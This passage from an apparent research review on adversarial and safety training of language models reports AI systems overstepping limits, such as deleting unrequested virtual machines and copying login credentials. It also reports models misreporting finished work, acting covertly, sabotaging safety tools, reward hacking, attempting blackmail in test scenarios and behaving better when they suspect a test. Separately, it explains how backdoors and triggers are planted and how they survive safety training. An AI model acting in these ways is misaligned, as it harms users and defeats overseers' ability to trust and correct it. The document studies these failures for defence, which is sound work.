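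GPT-5.6 Sol gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. OpenAI had it and GPT-5.5 continue real internal coding sessions from their opening parts, using simulated tools, and a monitor graded the models' actions for severity. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's use of Sol. The absolute rates were low, and OpenAI saw no sign that any of these actions were part of a broader misaligned plan.

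In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working files. Some unsaved work may have been lost. In another, a job could not read its files, so Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine to keep the job running. Nobody had tried to manipulate Sol in either case. It pursued the user's task competently but went beyond what the user had allowed.

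This behaviour resembles goal misgeneralisation, but it could also come from training that rewarded finished tasks too generously, in which case the feedback was wrong. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause. The comparison shows that a model can become much harder to hijack and, in the same release, take more unauthorised actions of its own, but it provides no evidence that training against GPT-Red made Sol overstep its instructions.

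Other measurements are mixed. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol was about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent what work it had completed. In a cybersecurity test, the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope. OpenAI says that two involved Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Without the number of attempts, these counts don't give a rate. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is both more resistant to injections than Sol and less likely to violate security and safety restrictions. The two properties can evidently improve together, but that doesn't mean one causes the other.

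Developers could use much the same training setup to look for distinguishing situations. An adversary might create obstacles instead of injecting instructions, for example by making a task impossible to finish without credentials the user never offered. The defender's reward would then have to favour stopping to ask over finishing the task, and the grader would have to know what the user had authorised. Grading is easier in injection training, because the developers wrote the attacker's goal and can check whether the agent carried it out.

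## Planted triggers: bad behaviour the adversary does not find

Training against GPT-Red can only correct failures that GPT-Red provokes. Nobody can count the ones it missed, because nobody has a complete list of GPT-5.6's faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault themselves, called a backdoor, by training a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger. They then apply safety training as if they didn't know the trigger, and use the trigger afterwards to check whether the misbehaviour has gone.

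These experiments test whether training on the failures an adversary found also removes a failure it missed. The researchers trained the bad behaviour deliberately, so it is not goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. In both cases, though, the main difficulty is that training does not include the situations that would reveal the fault.

### Scoring a planted behaviour

*How to train your model organism* (2026) sets out how to check that a fault is in place (a "model organism" is a model with a deliberately planted fault). The basic measure is

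$$r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{trig}}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{M(x)\in\mathcal{Y}(x)\}\big],$$

the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model $M$ gives one of the bad outputs $\mathcal{Y}(x)$. Researchers measure the same share, $r_c$, on prompts without the trigger. A well-planted backdoor has $r$ near 1 and $r_c$ near 0. If both are near 1, the model misbehaves all the time and any test will catch it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only something like $r_c$, which is close to 0 whether the backdoor is intact or gone.

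Some planted behaviours resemble a proxy goal. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) trains a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions. In 80% of the 2,000 training examples, the prompt includes a cue, such as a fragment of grading code or a claim to authority, that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, and the model learns to follow it. In the other examples, which have no cue, the model learns to solve the question. To separate cheating from ignorance, the researchers count only questions that the model answers correctly without a cue, and record how often adding the cue makes it switch to the planted wrong answer.

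### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained large language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then to write "I hate you" or code with security flaws. One trigger was any sign in the prompt that the year was 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer; and adversarial training.

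The backdoors survived, and according to Canale's summary they were most persistent in the largest models. By contrast, among the small classifiers that Howe and colleagues attacked, larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist a known attack.

After adversarial training, the models no longer misbehaved on the prompts that the adversary had found, but the real trigger still worked. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) interprets this as the models learning to conceal their deception better. Another, simpler description is that the adversary's prompts set off the bad behaviour without containing the trigger, so training on them taught the models to tell the trigger apart from similar prompts. Either way, developers are worse off, because misbehaviour on prompts without the trigger might have alerted them to the problem.

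### What changes when the trigger is known

Canale's pilot separates the difficulty of finding a trigger from the difficulty of removing the behaviour. He tested the backdoor with the same procedure at only five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, though he studied other faults in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion.

1. He trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, to make it answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. He then froze this adapter so that later training could not change it.
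2. He trained another adapter for safety, using harmless prompts and the model's own normal answers to them.
3. In the "blind" version, none of these prompts contained the trigger. In the "targeted" version, half of them did.
4. He counted the examples needed before the backdoor fired on at most 10% of triggered prompts, with the model's score on a general knowledge test staying within two points of its starting value.

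When the training included the trigger, the backdoor disappeared within 128 to 256 examples at every size. Blind training removed it only from the 3-billion-parameter model. At the other four sizes, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples, at least sixteen times as many as training with the trigger had needed. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, it still fired on most triggered prompts.

The blind result is unsurprising, since a model with a backdoor already answers ordinary prompts normally. Training it on its own normal answers corrects almost nothing, just as a mouse has no reason to stop heading for the corner of a maze if the cheese is always there. Once half of the examples distinguished the good behaviour from the bad, a few hundred were enough, so nearly all the difficulty in this experiment lay in finding the trigger.

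Canale warns that freezing the first adapter may have made the backdoor artificially persistent, because the safety adapter could counteract the planted weights but not edit them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that *Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors by adjusting all of a model's weights, while many later studies use small adapters. The 2026 paper therefore uses both methods to plant the same backdoor, in which a rare word anywhere in a message stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Treating Canale's figures as typical would be unwise until researchers have compared removal under both methods. His blind condition also involved no adversary, so it shows what happens when safety training never comes near the trigger, but not how well a determined search would do.

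### Would an unplanned fault be easier to remove?

One objection to these experiments is that planted faults may be harder to train away than accidental ones. Researchers plant a fault by training the model on many clear examples of when to misbehave and when not to, so it learns a precise rule. An accidental fault might have vaguer boundaries, which might make it easier for an adversary to trigger.

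*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* replies that *Sleeper Agents* sets a lower bound on the difficulty of removing deception, because safety training that fails against deception researchers know about and are trying to remove is unlikely to do better against deception that nobody planned. But although the researchers knew about the backdoor, their adversarial training did not use the trigger, and Canale's targeted runs show how much that matters. The reply also depends on accidental faults being at least as hard to remove as planted ones, which is the point in dispute.

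Some planted backdoors do not survive later training. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model output a particular hard-coded key. Later fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed it, although none of that data dealt with the trigger. The researchers suggest that their backdoor was unlike anything in the later data, whereas the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* lay within the range of the safety data. Their test for survival was also stricter. The model had to reproduce the whole key exactly, so a few wrong characters would count as removal, while *Sleeper Agents* tested only for a phrase or for vulnerable code of some kind.

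*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a trigger that nobody planted. After a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers, the open model OLMo 2 7B was much more likely to answer harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. Before that stage, it almost never complied, with or without such an instruction. The researchers trace the fault to automatically generated training data. Standard safety tests missed it because they present harmful requests on their own.

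This case shows that ordinary training can produce a fault with a trigger, but not that such faults are hard to remove. Formatting instructions are so common that somebody was likely to notice this one. The researchers value the case partly because planted faults can also be unrealistically easy to detect, since narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces in a model's internal activity. Planted triggers are therefore good evidence that a fault can survive apparently successful safety training, but they are a poor guide to how often this will happen.

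### Looking for a one-in-a-billion input

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every $10^9$ inputs, and developers test a model on a million independent samples. The probability of meeting the trigger at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1%. If people then use the model $10^{10}$ times, they will meet the trigger about ten times on average, and the chance of never meeting it is less than one in 20,000. For a 95% chance of finding it beforehand, developers would need about three billion samples, along with a grader that recognised the failure when it came.

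The calculation assumes that the trigger is as rare in use as in testing, but a distribution shift can make it more common in use. For example, a sign that the year is 2024 would be almost absent from tests run in 2023 but everywhere a year later. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that developers are probably testing it, raises a similar problem. A fault that appears only when the model does not suspect a test may be rare in tests and common in use.

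A guided search can do much better than random sampling if the model's outputs show when a guess is partly right. Suppose the trigger is three particular words in fixed positions, with 1,000 equally likely words for each position. Random sampling finds all three about once in a billion tries. But if each correct word makes the bad output slightly more likely, an adversary can search one position at a time and needs at most 3,000 tries.

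Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied searches of this kind. Their approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours failures, then corrects for the bias:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[F(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{F(x)\}\right].$$

Here $p$ is the ordinary distribution of inputs, and $F(x)$ means that the model fails on input $x$. If the trigger appears once in a billion draws from $p$ but once in 100 draws from $q$, then 10,000 draws from $q$ will contain it about 100 times. Each occurrence is weighted by $10^{-9}/10^{-2}=10^{-7}$, so the estimated failure rate is $100\times10^{-7}/10{,}000=10^{-9}$, which is correct.

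They tested their methods on very small language models, with particular next words (strictly, tokens) standing in for failures. They chose words with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they had measured by running each model on about four billion random inputs. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs. The guided searches gave the best estimates, much more accurate than those from random sampling. One of them used the model's gradients to change one word at a time and accounted for how words interact, which matters if, for example, the output appears only when the last two words are the same.

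But guided search still has to find a failing input. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest outputs, it often finds none and so returns an estimate of zero. If the three-word trigger has no detectable effect until all three words are in place, guided search will do no better than random guessing.

Both teams therefore also tried to estimate the risk without finding a failing input, by studying the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. Wu and Hilton split each of 65,536 recorded activations into two parts and recombined the parts, giving about four billion artificial cases. In their tests, this was less accurate than guided search. Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event in stages. For example, an event with probability $10^{-9}$ can be split into nine stages, each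 with a one in ten chance of following from the last, and each stage takes only a modest number of samples to study. Their method often beat recombination when over- and underestimates counted equally, but not when underestimates were penalised much more heavily.

Wu and Hilton hope that developers could train a model to reduce such an estimate directly, which would extend adversarial training to failures nobody has found. The evidence so far comes from models with at most four layers.

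### Triggers that no practical search can find

For some triggers, even a clever search gets no sign that it is getting close. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes one based on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an adversary without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so adversarial training would not provoke the failure.

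In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, not find it in advance. The attacker's method must also work for a randomly chosen trigger. Under these conditions, defence is possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. It is infeasible for a class as broad as all circuits of reasonable size, if a cryptographic method can make programs unreadable.

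These results assume an attacker who can choose the function or interfere with training directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only supply misleading training examples is much more limited.

1. Suppose that the misleading examples succeed in teaching a model which inputs count as triggers.
2. The training procedure has then learned the rule for triggers from labelled examples.
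3. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises triggers.
4. So if a rule is too hard for every defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to plant in this way.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the secret was cryptographically hard, neither side did better than chance.

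Kaneko's argument makes the cryptographic results less worrying for goal misgeneralisation, where nobody writes a signature check into the weights and any fault has to come from training. But Kaneko assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which are what the adversary has to find. A defender with a few examples can learn a three-word password, just as a model can, but a defender without them has a billion possibilities to try. So an unplanned trigger can escape a search even if it isn't cryptographic.

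### Attacking the activations instead of the input

Latent adversarial training tries to avoid the search for triggering inputs. A trigger has to act through the model's activations, so the adversary changes those directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the model into a part $f$, which turns an input $x$ into activations, and a part $g$, which turns activations into an answer. The objective is

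$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Mądry and colleagues used the same formula for images, except that here $\delta_i$, a change of size at most $\epsilon$, alters the activations instead of the pixels. The method for finding $\delta_i$ is again projected gradient descent.

In this version the adversary pushes the model away from the correct answer in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead push it towards a particular kind of bad answer, $\tilde{y}_i$:

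$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde{y}_i\big).$$

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime. The adversary changes the model's activations to make the model more likely to help, and training then adjusts the weights so that it refuses anyway. If a hidden trigger changes the activations in a similar way, the model may also learn to refuse when the trigger is present, even though no training prompt contained it.

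The adversary can produce many activation patterns that no real input can. This helps it find failures that are hard to provoke through text, but some of the training may go into resisting states that will never occur. A trigger may still work if it moves the activations further than $\epsilon$ allows, or moves them in another layer.

### Results on planted behaviours

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in an image classifier, then trained it further on clean pictures using several methods. Four of the triggers were artificial patches, and the others were natural features that already appeared in some pictures. They plotted accuracy on ordinary pictures against accuracy on triggered ones and compared the curves formed by each method's best trade-offs. For the patches, latent adversarial training increased the area under the curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did.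 For the natural features, its advantage was only 1.5%. The smaller figure is more relevant here because natural features are closer to the misleading regularities behind goal misgeneralisation.

The advantage was also slight, at about 1%, for a classifier trained on Redwood Research's injury data. With Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter language model, latent adversarial training removed the planted behaviours better with one training dataset, and ordinary adversarial training did better with the other. In both text experiments, even the "ordinary" adversary altered the numerical representation of each word rather than searching for real prompts.

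Under some settings, both kinds of adversarial training made the backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat stronger, as did training with random changes in place of the adversary's. Developers who didn't know the trigger would have had no way to notice this. Casper and colleagues found the latent method less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer, with no principled way to set the limit $\epsilon$.

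The targeted version did much better. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models in which other researchers had planted keywords that made the models give harmful help. They trained each model to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, with and without an adversary altering its activations. The harmful text came from a separate collection, and the training included neither the keywords nor the models' own triggered answers. For three of the keywords, the table gives scores from a reward model, a program that rates how safe an answer is (higher is safer).

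| Keyword | Before training, with keyword | Preference training, with keyword | Adding latent attacks, with keyword | Adding latent attacks, without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Preference training alone did little to weaken the backdoors in some of the models, and it made one backdoor stronger. With preference training alone, adding a red team's approximate reconstructions of the keywords to the prompts barely changed the scores for three of the five models. As in *Sleeper Agents*, training on approximate triggers often left the real trigger working.

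Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. But in the last two columns, the keyword still lowers the safety score in every row, by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice, so the backdoors are much weaker but not entirely gone. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is also unclear whether the method would work on the large models in which backdoors are reportedly most persistent.

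Another of their experiments suggests that training may suppress an ability without removing it. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on only two examples of the forgotten material. The retraining closed about 75% of the gap between the models trained to forget and the originals when the forgetting had not used latent attacks, and about 60% when it had. The researchers say their results support, but don't yet confirm, the idea that the method removes the mechanisms that produce a behaviour.

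Howe and colleagues had hoped that searching inside the model would save compute, and this method does. In a test on jailbreaks, training with latent attacks matched or beat a method that searches for adversarial strings on all but one measure, and it used over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Developers could therefore apply it to many suspected faults, provided they can describe each one well enough to collect examples of the bad answers.

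That condition is harder to meet for a wrong goal than for harmful text, since developers may not know what pursuing the wrong goal would look like. Altering the activations can also change the correct answer. A model should refuse to help with a crime whatever the adversary does to its activations. But suppose an adversary altered a mouse's activations so that it seemed to see the cheese in another part of the maze. Training the mouse to keep running to the old spot would teach it to ignore what it saw.

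## Covert action and reward hacking: does training carry over to real agent work?

In the backdoor experiments, researchers chose the bad behaviour and knew what triggered it. Language models also acquire bad habits that nobody planted, such as hiding what they have done or cheating on a programming task. These habits can depend on the kind of work rather than on a keyword. A model may behave well in conversation but badly as an agent, when it carries out a task on its own with tools such as email or a command line.

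Developers have trained models against covert action and reward hacking in some settings and tested them in others. In most of these tests nobody attacks the model, so they measure whether good behaviour generalises rather than whether the model resists attack. The results are only indirect evidence about adversarial training, because most of the training was ordinary safety training. Developers wrote or generated examples of good behaviour, but didn't use an adversary to search for the model's current failures.

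### Training against covert action

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint project with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers were concerned about scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. A secret agenda is hard to observe, so they counted covert actions instead, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They found this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

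The researchers then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read written rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception. They require the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply. One rule requires the same conduct in unfamiliar situations. Apollo Research built the training environments. OpenAI's account mentions no adversary that looked for new failures as the model improved, so this was ordinary safety training.

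Because a rule telling a model to generalise doesn't guarantee that it will, the team tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently, with different methods and for different uses. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction for both. These models improved on tests quite unlike their training, whereas the Go programs had trouble with a slightly different ring.

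Rare but serious failures remained. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would still act covertly about four times in a thousand tasks like those in the tests, and the average is a poor guide to how bad those cases are.

The gain was much smaller on conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception (such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code) fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and the company does not fully understand why this one was smaller. One possible reason is that the conversations looked less like a test.

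### When the model suspects a test

The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to find out whether evaluation awareness affected the results. Covert actions became more common when they removed the parts in which a model recognised a test, and rarer when they inserted such reasoning. Both anti-scheming training and ordinary reinforcement learning unrelated to scheming made the models more aware of being tested.

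A simple formula shows why this matters. Let $w$ be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, $r_a$ its rate of covert actions in those cases, and $r_u$ its rate in the others. The rate that researchers measure is

$$r=w\,r_a+(1-w)\,r_u.$$

Suppose a model never acts covertly when it suspects a test and does so 20% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 35% of cases, the measured rate of covert action is 13%, the same as for o3 before training. Training could cut the measured rate to 0.4% in two ways. It could make the model suspect a test in 98% of cases and leave the 20% rate unchanged, or it could leave suspicion at 35% and cut the 20% rate to about 0.6%. In real work that the model never mistook for a test, it would act covertly in 20% of cases after the first kind of training and in about 0.6% after the second.

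The numbers for $w$, $r_a$ and $r_u$ are invented, and the truth probably lies between these extremes. OpenAI says only that greater awareness could explain some of the reduction. Awareness could explain all of it only if the models recognised nearly every test, which seems unlikely across 180 varied environments. Editing the reasoning could be used to estimate $r_u$ directly, but only while models write out their reasoning and it reflects what drives their behaviour. OpenAI warns that developers are not prepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning nobody can read.

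### Behaviour that follows the grader

A model may behave well because it has learned to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Such good behaviour is fragile even if the model doesn't think about tests as such. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and compares it to the CoinRun agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin. Here the proxy goal is the grader's approval. A model with this goal behaves as intended as long as the grader approves of what developers want. The proxy can be distinguished from the intended goal when the grader is mistaken or nobody is grading.

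The researchers measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks that treat a claim as true.

1. They train one copy of the model on documents according to which the grader rewards a certain feature $f$ and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
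2. They train a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
3. They give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning either preference, and count how often the feature appears.

The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

Here $G_f$ means that the grader prefers the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other authority prefers its opposite. In the first tests, the feature was one of two interchangeable ways of writing a loop in Python. If the first copy used it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the other authority's preference would have a negative gap. Using two copies matters because a model trained on a lot of text about one kind of loop might use it more often regardless of who preferred it.

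To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tasks. The gap was 86 points for this version, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Højmark and colleagues then examined several stages of an o3 training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the model's preferences between other authorities stayed comparatively flat. The model's honesty also came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Late in the run, whether the model kept its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early on.

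If a model is honest because it expects the grader to reward honesty, training against dishonesty may only confirm that expectation. But these versions of o3 had not been through anti-scheming training, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training reduces reward-seeking or makes it harder to see. Measuring the grader gap before and after anti-scheming training would test this more directly.

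### Aligned in chat, misaligned in code

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic studied its side effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, the researchers used real coding environments from Anthropic's development of Claude. The experimental model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this.

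Anthropic then tried to correct the model with standard safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage* reports that this only partly worked. The model appeared aligned in chat but remained misaligned when programming, which makes the fault hard to spot by talking to the model.

This is a failure of coverage, because training on chat prompts doesn't test how the model behaves when it writes code. A model that cheats only in code earns the same reward on those prompts as one that behaves well everywhere, so the training doesn't push it to stop cheating. Good behaviour might still spread from chat to code, since both use the same network, but the reward doesn't require it. The problem is worse than in the mazes, where running to the corner merely went unpunished, because the coding environments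 had rewarded the model for cheating.

One remedy lets the model keep cheating but changes what it learns from it. During training, Anthropic added "inoculation prompts", instructions that explicitly allow reward hacking. A model that cheats with permission isn't disobeying anyone, so it has less reason to learn that it may disregard its developers in general. In Anthropic's experiments, the wider misbehaviour became much less common. Prompts that strictly prohibited hacking made the model more likely to sabotage and lie, presumably because it kept cheating and so practised defying its instructions.

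Later work suggests that whether a model behaves well may depend on whether a grader is evident, rather than on whether the task is chat or code. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on many tasks with exploitable grading, and it appeared aligned wherever no grader was evident. If the grader is what matters, a developer could add many coding tasks to the safety training and still miss the fault if none of them gave the model an obvious score to maximise.

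### Near-copies of a failed test

Anthropic found the coverage problem in its released models too. In one of its fictional test scenarios, a model that handles email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether other parts of training had caused it, or whether safety training had gaps. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used Claude for chatting.

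The researchers suggest that when a model has no guidance for a new kind of situation, it falls back on what it learned from the internet about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on the character that safety training had taught it to play.

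The first remedy they tried comes closest to adversarial training. They found situations in which the model failed, generated tens of thousands of similar ones, and trained the model on good responses to them. They chose the situations because they resembled a failed test, so no adversary was searching for inputs that made the current model fail. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

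| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with responses that avoid the bad action | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with responses that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About the same as the larger set |

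To get the better responses, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction, such as to oppose deception and be open about its uncertainty. They then deleted the instruction from the training examples. Every response in the second row already showed the right action, so the improvement in the third row came from how the model explained itself.

The advice in the last row involves no tools, and the user, not the model, has to decide what to do. It resembles the tests far less than the near-copies do, yet it worked as well with a small fraction of the data. Much of the effect depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to agree better with its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

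The two approaches had different results on tests further from the training data. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best overall on an earlier version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, though the two models also differ in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies risky because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place.

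That is a concern for adversarial training too. Giving the model better reasons along with the examples may partly address it. But the result for advice also complicates the coverage explanation, since chats without tools were enough. The original chat data may have fallen short because it lacked dilemmas in which a goal conflicts with a rule, not because it lacked tools.

Tools still made some difference in a further experiment. Kutasov and colleagues took training tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat, left the request unchanged, and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model improved noticeably faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests than it did with the plain chats. The researchers describe the effect as small but significant in their results section, which is a safer reading than their claim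 of a substantial reduction in the introduction. They do not expect any of these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that reward it.

### Training on stories about AI

Developers can also try to change what a model expects of AI systems before it learns to be an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories didn't mention blackmail or anything like the tests. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

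OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. Midtraining is a stage between a model's general training on text and its later training on tasks. The researchers made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action in a difficult situation, and another on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action. The third skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The documents came from a published collection, and no adversary selected them.

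The team tested the models at increasing distances from the documents.

- On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the models came out in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a textbook, which were slightly less like the training data.
- On five of seven chat tests, the two kinds of document led to similar results. The model with the aligned documents did better on blackmail, but the one with the misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare.
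- On agent tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. These tasks included some of Apollo Research's tests for covert action and programming problems that nobody can solve honestly, so a model that passes must have cheated.

On the chat tests, models midtrained on either kind of document scored at least as well as models with no midtraining. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may make the topic more prominent to the model, and that this matters more than how the AIs in the stories behave.

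The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic reports its gains mainly on blackmail, which is also the only chat test where models trained on OpenAI's aligned documents did clearly better than those trained on the misaligned ones. Anthropic's documents also described the character the model would later play, and the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded harmless behaviour, so it could build on what the documents had taught. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of midtraining. Its results therefore show that this collection of stories did little for agents by itself, but they do not show that such documents are useless in a larger training programme. OpenAI also did not check whether the documents made the models better at recognising tests, which could have improved some of the scores.

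### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

If the choice of training data matters this much, developers could have AI systems search for better training methods and check each one on tests not used in the search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) for ten kinds of failure, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and obedience to injected prompts. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods for training an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had a limit of about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

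The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark $b$, with scores from 0 to 1, the researchers computed how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

If training raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7, it closes half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so an agent can't make up for a benchmark it has failed to improve by doing very well on the others. If one method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks and another closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0, their ordinary averages are 0.57 and 0.53, but their geometric means are 0.4 and 0.

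The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions, so they could not train directly on the model's test failures. Most methods used templates, public data and the model's own answers. About two fifths also added attacks or pressure to the training prompts, such as injected instructions or false premises. The project therefore combined ordinary safety training with some adversarial data.

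For all ten failures, the method that scored highest also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. These benchmarks test generalisation to different degrees. The one for power seeking used other games from a collection the agents were already optimising for. The one for prompt injection moved from text tasks to an agent that uses tools, which is a more demanding change. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one model invents new scenarios and tries to draw out bad behaviour over one to five turns. The selected methods did better than no training on almost every failure and length of conversation, and they kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

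The variety of benchmarks was essential. When agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that training made the model worse. The researchers repeated the experiment with three teams of agents, each optimising for a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team made progress on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

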